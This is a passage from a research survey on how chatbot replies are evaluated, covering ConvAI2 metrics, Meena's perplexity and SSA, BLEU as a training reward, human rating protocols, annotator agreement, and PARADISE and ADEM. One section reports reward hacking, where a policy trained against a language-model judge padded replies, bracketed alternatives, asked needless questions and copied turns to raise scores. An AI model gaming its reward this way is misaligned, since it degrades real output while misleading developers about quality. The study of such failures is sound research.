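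Hits@1 had a related weakness. The organisers added one more wrong answer to the list of candidate replies, a copy of what the other person had just said. People almost never repeat the last message word for word, so this should have been easy to reject, but most models' accuracy fell, although Hugging Face's held up best. Real replies tend to share words with the message before them, and the models had apparently learned to rely on this.

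None of this explains why people preferred Lost in Conversation. The organisers checked reply length, rare words and repetition, and found no clear answer. Of Hugging Face's replies, 97% were unique, against 86% of Lost in Conversation's. Two annotators from the organising team then reread a sample of the conversations without knowing which system was which. They agreed with the workers, and a common complaint was that Hugging Face's chatbot asked too many questions. In its 100 conversations, it began a reply with a word like "what" or "where" 107 times, while people did so 12 times.

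The organisers offer this only as a tentative explanation, but all three metrics would miss such a fault. Each question might have been reasonable on its own, and the metrics always tested the model partway through a conversation between two people, so the conversation never included the model's own earlier questions. The metrics missed contradictions for the same reason. One chatbot claimed to be a snowboard instructor and then said it worked for a food company.

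Hugging Face's description of its entry makes the gap less surprising. *TransferTransfo* (Wolf, Sanh and colleagues, 2019) explains that the team trained the model both to predict the next word of human replies and to tell the real reply from random ones, which are essentially the perplexity and hits@1 tests. The paper also suggests that the model's perplexity was so low partly because many conversations open with the same pleasantries and because speakers copy from their persona sentences. Predicting "Hello, how are you?" improves the score without making the chatbot better to talk to.

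### Meena

Just over a year later, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google (2020) reported in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* that perplexity was an excellent guide to quality. They introduced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation.

They also introduced a human score to compare with perplexity, the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA). Workers judge whether each reply makes sense in context and, if it does, whether it is specific to that context. "That's nice" makes sense after "I love tennis" but would fit dozens of other remarks, while a reply about Roger Federer is specific. SSA is the mean of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

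The team added the second question, whether a reply is specific, to penalize generic replies. They built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft. They judged none of GenericBot's replies specific, so its SSA, the average of the two percentages, was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

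The researchers trained many versions of Meena with different sizes, designs and training times, and had workers hold 100 conversations with each. Perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA, a correlation of about −0.96. The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, reached an SSA of 72%, compared with 86% for people. Mitsuku, a hand-built chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize five times, scored 56%, though the team tested its public version, not the one that competed.

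The Meena result is much stronger evidence for perplexity than ConvAI2's is against it, but it covers a narrower case. Every point on Meena's graph was a version of the same chatbot, trained on the same data. Lower perplexity then mostly means that a version has learned the data better, so it is unsurprising that it also talks better. The ConvAI2 teams, by contrast, used different data, designs and ways of producing replies. SSA also judges one reply at a time, so a chatbot that asks people too many questions could still score well. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge that SSA leaves out qualities such as empathy and humour, and that its relationship with perplexity might not hold at still lower perplexities.

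### The same perplexity, different replies

A neural chatbot produces only probabilities, and a separate procedure called decoding turns them into a reply. Changing the decoding procedure does not change perplexity.

Meena's replies depended heavily on the method used to choose them. When asked why it liked the ocean, the version with a perplexity of 10.2 gave answers such as "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." under beam search, which looks for the most probable reply. When the team instead drew 20 replies at random from the same probabilities and kept the most probable one, the answers mentioned snorkelling, Hawaii and a degree in marine biology.

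Drawing 20 candidate replies instead of 1 raised SSA by about 10 points, but drawing 400 made the replies less sensible than drawing 20. Choosing each word from only the 40 most probable raised the best version's SSA from 72% to 74%. Meena still repeated itself towards the end of about a third of conversations. A simple rule that discarded repetitive candidates raised SSA to 79%, which closed half of the original gap to human level without changing perplexity.

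*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), the paper on Facebook's rival chatbot, BlenderBot, similarly reports that two models with equal perplexity can give "vastly different results" when they use different decoding methods. Unlike the Google team, Facebook's team found that beam search could work well with carefully chosen settings. In direct comparisons, people found BlenderBot more engaging than Meena 75% of the time.

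Perplexity is even more misleading when applied to the chatbot's own writing. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) had a language model write 5,000 passages with each of several decoding methods and measured their perplexity. A model can easily write text that is more probable than human text, but it tends to lack variety and get stuck in loops. The paper argues for aiming at the perplexity of human writing instead of the lowest possible. So rewarding a policy for writing text that is probable under a language model would push it towards repetition. The KL penalty in RLHF does not have this effect, because a reply gains nothing from being probable under both the policy and the starting model.

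### BLEU as a reward

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that BLEU works surprisingly well as a reward for training language models on one kind of task, following instructions, despite its poor record at picking out good chatbots.

One paper tested BLEU on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. Stronger models wrote reference answers for each prompt, and the paper measured how often users had preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score. With five references, BLEU agreed with users 74.2% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter reward model agreed 76.7% of the time, and the paper gives both 75.6% and 77.6% for a 27-billion-parameter one. Always choosing the longer answer matched users' preferences 65.1% of the time.

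These figures are not directly comparable with Liu and colleagues' correlations, because choosing between two answers is a different test from rating one. The material was also very different. For example, one user asked for the world's population in 2000 and wanted the answer in both Ukrainian and English. A good answer has to contain the figure 6.1 billion and text in both languages, so it will share n-grams with any other good answer. The answers were also at least ten words long, so BLEU had more to match than it does in a tweet.

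Agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the reference. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72% agreement, but one from a very small Qwen model gave 60.9%, worse than always picking the longer answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, gave only 69.5%, probably because its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared.

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in reinforcement learning. From a pool of 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, they chose the 5,000 on which each starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. For comparison, they trained some copies on the 8-billion-parameter reward model's scores and others to imitate the reference answers directly. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, judged by GPT-4.1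 mini.

| Starting model | Before training | BLEU reward | Reward model | Imitation, same number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 |

Random rewards brought the larger Qwen model only to 35.3 and made the smaller one worse, so BLEU was clearly a useful training signal. Two of the paper's authors also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote each answer. They judged the BLEU-trained model better than or tied with the one trained with a reward model in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases, though they agreed with each other only moderately. On an automatic test of factual accuracy, the BLEU-trained model did better on two sets of questions and about equally well on a third.

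In the last column of the table, training a model to imitate the references for the same number of steps worked about as well as rewarding it for resembling them, and clearly better on the smaller Qwen model. BLEU also had an advantage over the reward model, which had to score each answer without a reference. The experiment therefore supports the value of good reference answers more than it supports counting n-grams.

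The researchers also optimized for BLEU for only 1,250 steps, and did not test whether longer training would produce an equivalent of ConvAI2's nonsense sentence. The smaller Qwen model trained with BLEU began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", which was in fewer than 1% of the references. The version trained with a reward model used "Sure!" more often, so the researchers suspect that reinforcement learning amplified a tendency already present in Qwen.

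Other researchers remain sceptical of overlap metrics. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which these metrics agreed poorly with human judgements of long answers. BLEUBERI's good results came from a specific combination of clear instructions, strong references and answers of similar length.

### A judge that reads the reference

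*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) tried using a language model to compare replies with the reference in everyday conversation. This failed badly, even though a language model, unlike BLEU, can recognise the same meaning in different words.

In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to predict what a person would say next in DailyDialog, a collection of short written conversations about daily life. Another copy of the same model acted as judge. It gave each reply two scores from 0 to 1, one for having the same meaning as the real reply and one for including all of its information. The model being trained wrote 16 replies at a time and learned from each reply's total score. One version replied directly, and another wrote out some reasoning first.

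The researchers chose the two criteria because, on 50 examples, Claude Opus 4.5's scores for both correlated above 0.5 with human ratings. They dropped two other criteria, intention and style, because the correlations were only about 0.35. Claude was too expensive to use throughout training, but the small Qwen judge's scores correlated over 0.5 with Claude's. By the standards of 2016, the Qwen judge was a very good metric.

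The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it, while the policy became much worse at predicting what people really said. The table also shows how often two human annotators preferred the model's reply to the real one, without knowing which was which.

| Training | Mean log-probability of real replies | Preferred to the real reply |
|---|---|---|
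| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitation of real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Reasoning rewarded for predicting real replies | −1.24 | 49.75% |

If these figures are averages per token, as their size suggests, the starting model's perplexity was about 35. Imitation reduced it to about 6, and training on the judge's score with reasoning raised it to about 27,000.

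The fall in the probability of human replies was a fault here because the whole task was to predict what people would say, and the annotators' preferences confirm that the replies had become worse. The same fall would not necessarily be a fault in an assistant, because developers want it to answer better than the average person, and any training that changes its style will make ordinary human replies less likely.

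The policy had found several ways to get high scores from the judge. It wrote very long replies, which were more likely to include whatever the real reply contained. It put alternative replies in brackets. It confirmed details that nobody had questioned, asked needless questions and repeated recent turns word for word, the same copying that had fooled the ConvAI2 models. When the researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, the policy found others. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but nobody trained a policy against Claude's scores, so this is only weak evidence that Claude would be harder to exploit as the judge.

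The most successful method used the reference reply, y, to score the model's reasoning instead of a generated reply. The model wrote some reasoning, z, about the conversation, x, and the reward was the log-probability it then gave to y. Training maximised the average of log p(y | x, z) over the model's own reasoning, which is never more than the reply's overall log-probability, log p(y | x). It also taught the model to predict the reply better from that reasoning. The policy could not gain reward by padding a reply, because the reward depended only on the probability of a fixed human one. The experiment used one small model and one narrow set of conversations, and the gain over plain imitation was modest, but the contrast with the judge was large.

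### When a reference helps

References work best when there are few good answers. A sentence has a limited number of sensible translations, so one or two references provide most of the information needed to score a translation. Liu and colleagues also expected BLEU to do better in systems that first decide what to say, such as a restaurant's name and price range, and then only have to put it into words, but they had not tested this.

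Adding references helps to the extent that they cover the possible answers. Five references were useful for BLEUBERI's prompts. In open conversation, according to earlier work that Liu and colleagues cite, BLEU scores did not correlate strongly with human judgments even when there were several references. A variant that used human ratings of each reference had a weak to moderate correlation.

Comparing a reply only with a reference also leaves out the conversation. Lowe and colleagues reverse the movie example, so that the reference is enthusiastic about the Turing film and the chatbot proposes something active instead. Both replies suit a suggestion to see a movie, but only the reference would make sense if the question had been whether the other person had heard of any good movies. The chatbot's BLEU score is the same in both cases because neither reply has changed.

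Sometimes only part of the reference matters. BLEU agreed poorly with users' judgments on mathematics, probably because the same result can be written in many ways. A program that checks only the final answer avoids this problem. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) tries to extend that approach to open-ended writing. A language model extracts points of content and style from a reference answer in advance, and fixed rules then check the policy's answer for them. The paper argues that rules take less compute than a reward model and are harder to exploit. But F1 was also a fixed rule, and nine common words scored higher on it than every entrant in ConvAI2, so the method depends heavily on which points the language model extracts.

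Scoring a model against a human-written reference can also penalise it for improving on that reference. People preferred the output of OpenAI's summariser to the human references more often than not, but a metric that gave full marks only for matching the reference would have marked down many of its improvements.

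## How much does a human verdict depend on how it is asked for?

Researchers rejected BLEU because its scores didn't match human ratings, a reason that assumes the ratings are a sound standard. But people's verdicts depend on the protocol, the procedure a researcher uses to collect them. Two protocols can rank the same two chatbots in opposite orders, and anyone who collects data for a reward model has to choose a protocol.

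### The choices in a protocol

A judge can score one chatbot at a time on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5 (a Likert rating), or choose between two chatbots (a pairwise comparison). People use scales differently, and Roller and colleagues point out that the first chatbot a judge meets can influence all of that judge's later scores. Pairwise comparison needs no shared scale, but it can produce a winner even when both chatbots are bad.

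A judge can rate each reply or the whole conversation, and can either take part in the conversation or read it afterwards. Participants know what they wanted from the chatbot, but using readers lets researchers reuse old transcripts, so they can compare a new chatbot with last year's without running the old one again.

The judges may be crowdworkers (members of the public paid per task online), experts or real users. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) notes that experts agree with one another more than crowdworkers do and detect smaller differences. But experts are harder to recruit, and a chatbot's intended users may be neither experts nor crowdworkers. In the first Alexa Prize, volunteer Amazon employees rated the chatbots 20% lower on average than ordinary users did, although the two groups' scores correlated at 0.93, according to *Achieving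 Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022).

By 2019, dialogue researchers mostly used two methods. In single-reply comparison, an onlooker read part of a conversation between two people and chose between two chatbots' next replies. A chatbot that said the same thing every time could do well, because the onlooker never saw its earlier replies. In whole-conversation rating, a participant chatted with a chatbot for a few minutes and then scored it. Participants could notice repetition, but their scores were so noisy that similar chatbots were often statistically indistinguishable.

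### ACUTE-Eval

*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) combined the strengths of both. An onlooker reads two complete conversations side by side and chooses between two highlighted speakers, one from each. Each worker could do only a few comparisons. The first was a check that paired a conversation between two people with one involving a weak chatbot, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who preferred the chatbot.

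The researchers also tested the wording of the question by showing workers the same pair of conversations, one between people and one with a poor, repetitive chatbot, and collecting about 20 answers to each of 13 questions. When the question was "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?", 69.6% of workers gave the majority answer. When workers were told to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and asked which was more interesting, 86.7% did. The researchers kept the wordings with the most agreement. With so few answers, a gap of 17 points could easily be chance, and workers can all agree on an answer while misunderstanding what the researchers meant to ask.

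To save money, Li and colleagues also tried self-chat, in which a chatbot plays both sides of the conversation and people only judge the transcripts. Six of the seven chatbots they tested ranked in the same order as when they had talked to people. The exception was Hugging Face's entry from ConvAI2, which fell from fourth place to last because its self-chats quickly degenerated. The ConvAI2 organisers' retrieval baseline beat it in 74% of self-chat comparisons but in only 45% of comparisons where both had talked to people. Facebook's team later used self-chat for some design choices in BlenderBot and, according to *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, kept human conversations for the final tests.

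Li and colleagues present ACUTE-Eval as more sensitive than Likert ratings, and on most of their questions it was. On how engaging the chatbots were, however, Likert ratings showed significant differences in 5 of 9 pairings, while ACUTE-Eval showed them in 3 with human conversations and all 9 with self-chat. Some of the self-chat differences may only reflect the Hugging Face chatbot's collapse in self-chat.

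### Five protocols and four chatbots

Smith and colleagues, most of them also at Facebook, compared five evaluation protocols on four similar versions of BlenderBot. The first was the standard model, with 2.7 billion parameters. The second was the same model without its rule that every reply must be at least 20 tokens long. The third had 90 million parameters. The fourth had 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit but not further trained on purpose-built conversations.

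Crowdworkers played a persona and exchanged six messages each way with a chatbot. In the per-turn pairwise protocol, two chatbots each offered a reply at every turn, and the conversation continued from the reply the worker chose. The two whole-conversation pairwise protocols both used ACUTE-Eval, one with human conversations and the other with self-chat. In the single-chatbot protocols, workers marked each reply as good or not, then rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5. The table shows how often the standard BlenderBot won when workers were asked which chatbot they would prefer.

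| Protocol | Against no minimum length | Against smaller model | Against Reddit-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Pairwise, conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Pairwise, self-chat | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| One chatbot, each turn | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| One chatbot, final rating | 58% | 60% | 71% |

For the single-chatbot rows, the researchers repeatedly drew ratings of two chatbots at random and counted how often BlenderBot's were higher. The per-turn rows leave out the opening turns and count whichever chatbot did better in each conversation as its winner, which widens the gaps. With every turn counted equally, the 74% in the top row falls to 63% and the 93% to 80%.

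The preference for longer replies was strong only when workers saw both chatbots' replies together. Smith and colleagues suggest that seeing the replies side by side made the difference in length obvious. Workers who chose the longer replies often gave reasons such as "detailed" and "information", while those who chose the shorter ones wrote "simple", "short" and "direct".

The researchers expected the standard BlenderBot to be better, so they treated a protocol as more sensitive the more often it won. That expectation is reasonable in the comparison with the Reddit-only model, whose replies often did not fit the conversation, but weaker in the comparison on length. People who talked to one chatbot at a time barely preferred the version with longer replies, so seeing replies side by side may have revealed a real preference or created one. The same doubt applies to reward models that favour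 long answers, since their training data usually come from side-by-side choices.

People spotted nonsense more easily when they took part in the conversation. Workers who were asked mid-conversation which chatbot sounded more human favoured BlenderBot over the Reddit-only model in 93% of conversations. People who only read the finished conversations favoured it 54% of the time.

No protocol showed much difference between the large and small BlenderBots. On the preference question, the large one won only 26% of first turns, apparently because it opened with "Hi" or "Hello" less often. A protocol that counts every turn equally gives that greeting as much weight as any later reply.

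When Smith and colleagues used workers' marks for each turn to predict their final scores, later turns generally counted for more, which suggests a recency bias. Scores also changed so much from day to day, perhaps because different workers were available, that the researchers had to run all four chatbots at the same time. They split the data into blocks of 45 minutes' work and calculated BlenderBot's win rate in each. The win rates had a standard deviation of 14 to 16 percentage points for final ratings and 6 to 9 for self-chat comparisons, which are quicker and so give more verdicts per block.

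### Making ratings repeatable

Ji and colleagues showed that careful quality control can make crowd ratings much more stable. Each worker talked to six chatbots and, after each conversation, rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with seven statements about the chatbot, such as that it was fun or that it kept repeating itself. One of the six was deliberately bad and replied with random lines from other conversations, with some words swapped for random ones.

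The researchers excluded any worker who did not rate the bad chatbot significantly below the others. A worker who gives everything full marks fails this check but would pass one based on good conversations. The check removed 76 of 249 workers in one run and 109 of 248 in a repeat.

They then standardised each worker's scores by subtracting the worker's average and dividing by the worker's standard deviation. Scores of 90, 80 and 70 from a generous worker and 50, 40 and 30 from a harsh one both become 1, 0 and −1.

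Overall scores for ten systems correlated at 0.969 between the two runs, even though workers chose their own topics. The wide range of systems, from old recurrent networks to transformers, helped because large differences are easier to reproduce. The two runs agreed for 82% of pairs on whether one system was significantly better than the other. The least repeatable statement was that the chatbot was obviously a machine, with a correlation of 0.65 between runs. BLEU-4 ranked the systems almost backwards; its correlation with the human scores was −0.88.

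*Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) describes an attempt to repair existing ratings. Users of Gunrock, the chatbot that won the 2018 Alexa Prize, had rated from one to five how likely they were to talk to it again. Of 3,608 conversations about films, 44% received a five. An expert reread 50 of the conversations rated five and gave 27 a four or less.

Two researchers then compared about 400 pairs of conversations. When the users' ratings differed by one point, the researchers' choice contradicted them 45% of the time, which is close to chance. When the ratings differed by four points, it contradicted them 16% of the time.

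Liang and colleagues used the noisy ratings to train a model, CMADE, that predicts which of two conversations is better. They first trained it to tell real conversations from copies with one line replaced at random, then smoothed each rating by averaging those of the 50 most similar conversations. Finally, they removed the ratings that made predictions worse on 200 of the expert comparisons. On the other 203, CMADE was right 89.2% of the time, compared with 73.0% for the same kind of model trained on the raw ratings.

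For example, the method flagged a rating of five for a conversation in which the chatbot failed to recognise Harry Potter and the user ended with "stop i gotta go". That score looks like a mistake. But a method that treats the experts as correct will also remove high ratings from users who did enjoy a conversation that experts found poor.

### What preference datasets inherited

Most reward models learn from comparisons of single replies, the protocol that Li and colleagues criticised in chatbot research. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes judging replies to a single prompt as the standard approach, though some recent methods learn from whole conversations.

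Asking people to rate replies would produce different data from asking them to choose between two. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people rated replies from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose between pairs of the same replies. The choice did not match the ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons, though this figure overstates the conflict because it counts a choice between equally rated replies as a mismatch. People also saw the mismatched replies as closer in quality than the others. But the researchers also found that people valued different things in the two tasks, for example rating a denser reply higher but choosing the more accurate one when they saw both side by side.

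The protocol also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label tens of thousands of replies, both with ratings and with side-by-side choices. They trained a reward model on each set of labels and used it to pick the best of several replies. They then measured how often each resulting system, and the original model, beat a reference. When people judged by choosing side by side, the system trained on choices improved on the original by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people gave ratings, the system trained on choices gained 4 points and the one trained on ratings gained 5. A developer who trains and tests with side-by-side choices may therefore see a larger improvement than ratings would show.

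Comparing pairs seems to make judges more consistent with one another. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which studied aesthetic judgements, individual annotators' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave ratings. One annotator gave the lowest or highest possible rating 10% of the time, and another 81% of the time.

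### How far annotators agree

Agreement between annotators varies widely across datasets. In Bansal and colleagues' study, an annotator matched the combined verdict of three others 62.7% of the time. For *TaP* (2025), which compared annotators on 300 pairs of replies, the figure was close to 80%. Better instructions can increase agreement. After *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images and text, improved its instructions, the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

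Part of the agreement comes from how pairs and labellers are selected. *Multimodal RewardBench* excludes pairs on which three annotators gave three different answers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that OpenAI chose its labellers partly for their agreement with its own researchers.

People do not always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

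These rates limit how accurate a reward model can appear. Suppose people have stable preferences but express them correctly only with probability p each time they are asked. Two answers from the same person then match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. At that value of p, a reward model that predicted everyone's true preference perfectly would match only 80% of their recorded choices. The sample is small, and a second answer of "about the same" counted as a change, so the real limit may be somewhat higher.

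Some human verdicts may not express a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated judgements in two datasets with scores from 0 to 100. One annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a friendly greeting, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version 0. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

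Less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, so their errors did not simply cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Those who remained were not necessarily right, since someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that demographics and political views explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers cannot avoid it by selecting annotators on those traits.

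Consistent annotators can still disagree because they want different things. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. If 60% of labellers want brisk answers and 40% want warm ones, a majority vote on each pair will always favour the brisk answer, and the reward model will learn nothing about the other 40%. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tries to keep information about the minority by using datasets with several labels per pair, such as MultiPref and HelpSteer3. Its models train on the share of labels each reply received, and some predict a spread of scores as well as an average.

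Most preference data do not record why a reply won. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that even trained annotators often came across pairs that were ambiguous or depended on context. When the data mixed pairs with opposite preferences, reward models tended to rely on irrelevant features such as text formatting. Writing down in advance what kind of preference a pair was meant to test reduced the problem and also improved language models' labels.

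### Language models as annotators

Language models that agree with human annotators may still be poor at predicting which answers users prefer to their own questions. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time and with people up to 90.33% of the time, more than people agreed with one another. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where users judged answers to their own questions, a language model matched their clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%. These judges could see the users' stored memories, yet they did only about as well as always guessing the more common preference. A model trained on these users' choices reached 72.8%.

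The two studies used different material, so the gap has several possible causes. One is that a language model always judges as an onlooker, so it may agree well with other onlookers and still misjudge what the person who asked the question wanted. The judges were much more likely than the users to choose replies that used personal memories.

Language models are also easily swayed in side-by-side comparisons. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open models judge pairs of replies, then rewrote each losing reply to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges switched to the rewritten reply in about 35% of cases when they compared the two replies directly, but in only 9% when they scored each one separately.

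In another test, the judges were supposed to assess only whether replies followed the formatting instructions, and both replies followed all of them. When the judges scored the replies separately, they gave both the same score 85% to 93% of the time, but when they compared them directly, they called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time. Like the people who compared BlenderBot's long and short replies, they reacted to a difference that they might have ignored when scoring one reply at a time.

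However, separate scoring is not necessarily more accurate. A judge that gave every reply a 5 would never be swayed, but its scores would be useless. Tripathi and colleagues also had no objective test that the rewritten replies had kept the same quality, so some of the switches may have been reasonable.

### What single replies leave out

A labeller who sees only one prompt and two replies cannot tell that a reply repeats something the chatbot said two turns ago. Contradictions like those in ConvAI2 are just as hard to spot, because each conflicting reply could win its own comparison.

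Adding the earlier conversation to the prompt helps only if that conversation includes the chatbot's own replies. A verdict on a whole conversation covers repetition and contradiction, but it does not show which reply caused the problem.

In Smith and colleagues' per-turn pairwise protocol, the person having the conversation chooses between two chatbots' replies at every turn. Workers who preferred the standard BlenderBot to the Reddit-only model often used words such as "contradicts" and "flows" in their reasons. The protocol yielded about 40 usable choices per hour of work. At that rate, the nearly 65,000 comparisons in OpenAI's summary project would take about 1,600 hours, and long answers would take longer to read than small talk. The conversations also mix replies from both chatbots, so one may lose a turn for contradicting something that only the other said.

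## How were models first trained to predict human ratings of replies?

Every new version of a chatbot needs a new round of human ratings. It is cheaper to collect ratings once, fit a model that predicts them, and use the model to rate later versions. Dialogue researchers first tried this in the 1990s, on spoken systems for tasks such as train enquiries.

### PARADISE

*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) began by comparing two Italian train-enquiry systems that handled misheard words differently. When a caller asked to go from Torino to Milano, system A asked whether they wanted to go from Trento to Milano, yes or no. System B asked what time they wanted to leave Merano and relied on the caller to object. System A completed more tasks, but its conversations were about twice as long. Nobody could settle which system was better without knowing how much callers minded failed tasks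 and long conversations.

PARADISE estimates this from a survey. Users carry out set tasks and rate their satisfaction, and linear regression then finds the weights that best predict those ratings:

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ is task success, the share of details such as cities and times that the system and user got right, corrected for lucky guesses. Each cᵢ is a quantity the dialogue should minimise, such as the number of utterances, or of utterances spent repairing a misunderstanding. N puts all the measures on the same scale by standardising them, as Ji and colleagues did with their workers' ratings. The regression estimates the weights α and wᵢ.

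The paper illustrates the method with invented data from 16 users. Success got a weight of 0.40 and repairs 0.78, and together they explained 92% of the variation in satisfaction. The formula leaves out the total number of utterances because that total rose and fell almost exactly with the number of repairs. The formula can then score part of a conversation, such as the part where a system corrects the departure city. System A was 0.71 standard deviations above average on success and 0.72 above on repairs, while System B was 0.71 and 0.94 below.

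A: 0.40 × 0.71 − 0.78 × 0.72 = −0.28

B: 0.40 × (−0.71) − 0.78 × (−0.94) = 0.45

System B wins although it fails more often, because these imaginary users minded repairs about twice as much as failures.

Once the weights are known, researchers can estimate satisfaction without asking users again. But Walker and colleagues warned against applying a formula to other systems or tasks without testing it. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes tests in which researchers fitted the formula to one system and applied it to another. The formula predicted satisfaction much better for TOOT than for ANNIE, and it could not distinguish between groups of users. Even so, PARADISE remained a common baseline more than two decades after its introduction, according to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021).

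### ADEM

Lowe and colleagues describe PARADISE as perhaps the first learned evaluation function for dialogue. They could not use it for small talk, which has no task to complete, so they designed their metric, ADEM, to work from the text alone.

The team had crowdworkers rate the overall quality of 4,104 replies to 1,026 Twitter conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. Some replies came from people and the rest from three chatbots. To save money, the team collected only one score per reply. In trials, it had also asked narrower questions, but workers agreed little on some of these, and their scores for staying on topic mostly matched their overall scores.

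ADEM turned text into numbers with two recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, or vector, after each word. The first network read the words of each message, and the second combined the messages into a vector for the whole conversation. The researchers trained both networks without ratings, as part of a chatbot that predicted the next tweet, and then left them unchanged. They also compressed each vector from 2,000 numbers to 50.

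This gave them a vector **c** for the conversation, **r** for the human reference reply and **r̂** for the reply under evaluation. The score is

score = (**c**ᵀM**r̂** + **r**ᵀN**r̂** − α) / β

The first term measures how well the reply fits the conversation, and the second measures how closely it matches the reference. M and N are grids of weights that determine which features of the vectors count, and the constants α and β bring the result into the range 1 to 5.

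Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with **c** = (1, 2) and **r** = (2, 1), and that M and N left the vectors unchanged. A reply with the vector (1, 1) would get 3 from each term. With α = −6 and β = 3, its score would be (3 + 3 + 6) / 3 = 4. A reply with the vector (1, −1) would get −1 from the first term and 1 from the second, for a score of 2.

Training adjusted M and N to minimise the squared difference between ADEM's scores and the workers' scores, plus a small penalty on large weights. Each vector has 50 numbers, so M and N contain 5,000 weights in total, and the team had 2,872 ratings to fit them. Before this training, the match between the vectors had almost no relation to human ratings.

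ADEM's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with human ratings on 616 replies it had not seen, compared with 0.10 for the best word-overlap metric. A version of ADEM that compared the reply only with the reference reached 0.35, and one that compared it only with the conversation reached 0.37, so the reference was less essential than ADEM's design implied.

ADEM tended to avoid extreme scores. Someone on Twitter asked whether they were out of "twitter jail" yet, and a person replied, "did you tweet too much?" A worker gave this reply a 5, but ADEM gave it 3.2. The researchers attribute this to the squared error, which favors middle scores when the right score is uncertain. If a reply seems equally likely to deserve a 1 or a 5, a guess of 3 has a squared error of 4 either way, while a guess of 5 has a squared error of 0 or 16, which averages 8.

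At the system level, the correlation was 0.95, but that figure rests on four points, one of which was the human writers.

In a harder test, the researchers checked whether ADEM could score replies from a chatbot whose replies were not in its training data. They removed one source from the training data at a time, retrained ADEM, and tested it only on replies from that source.

| Source left out of training | Spearman correlation on its replies |
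|---|---|
| Retrieval by matching words | 0.19 |
| Retrieval by neural network | 0.03 |
| Neural chatbot that writes its own replies | 0.15 |
| People | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.14 |

Lowe and colleagues conclude that ADEM generalises to every source except the neural retrieval system. That conclusion is generous, since the result for the neural chatbot also fell just short of statistical significance. Part of the drop in correlation from 0.43 is probably unavoidable, because replies from one source vary less in quality than replies from four. But the purpose of a metric is to judge new chatbots, and ADEM was of little use for scoring their individual replies.

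### Doing without ratings and references

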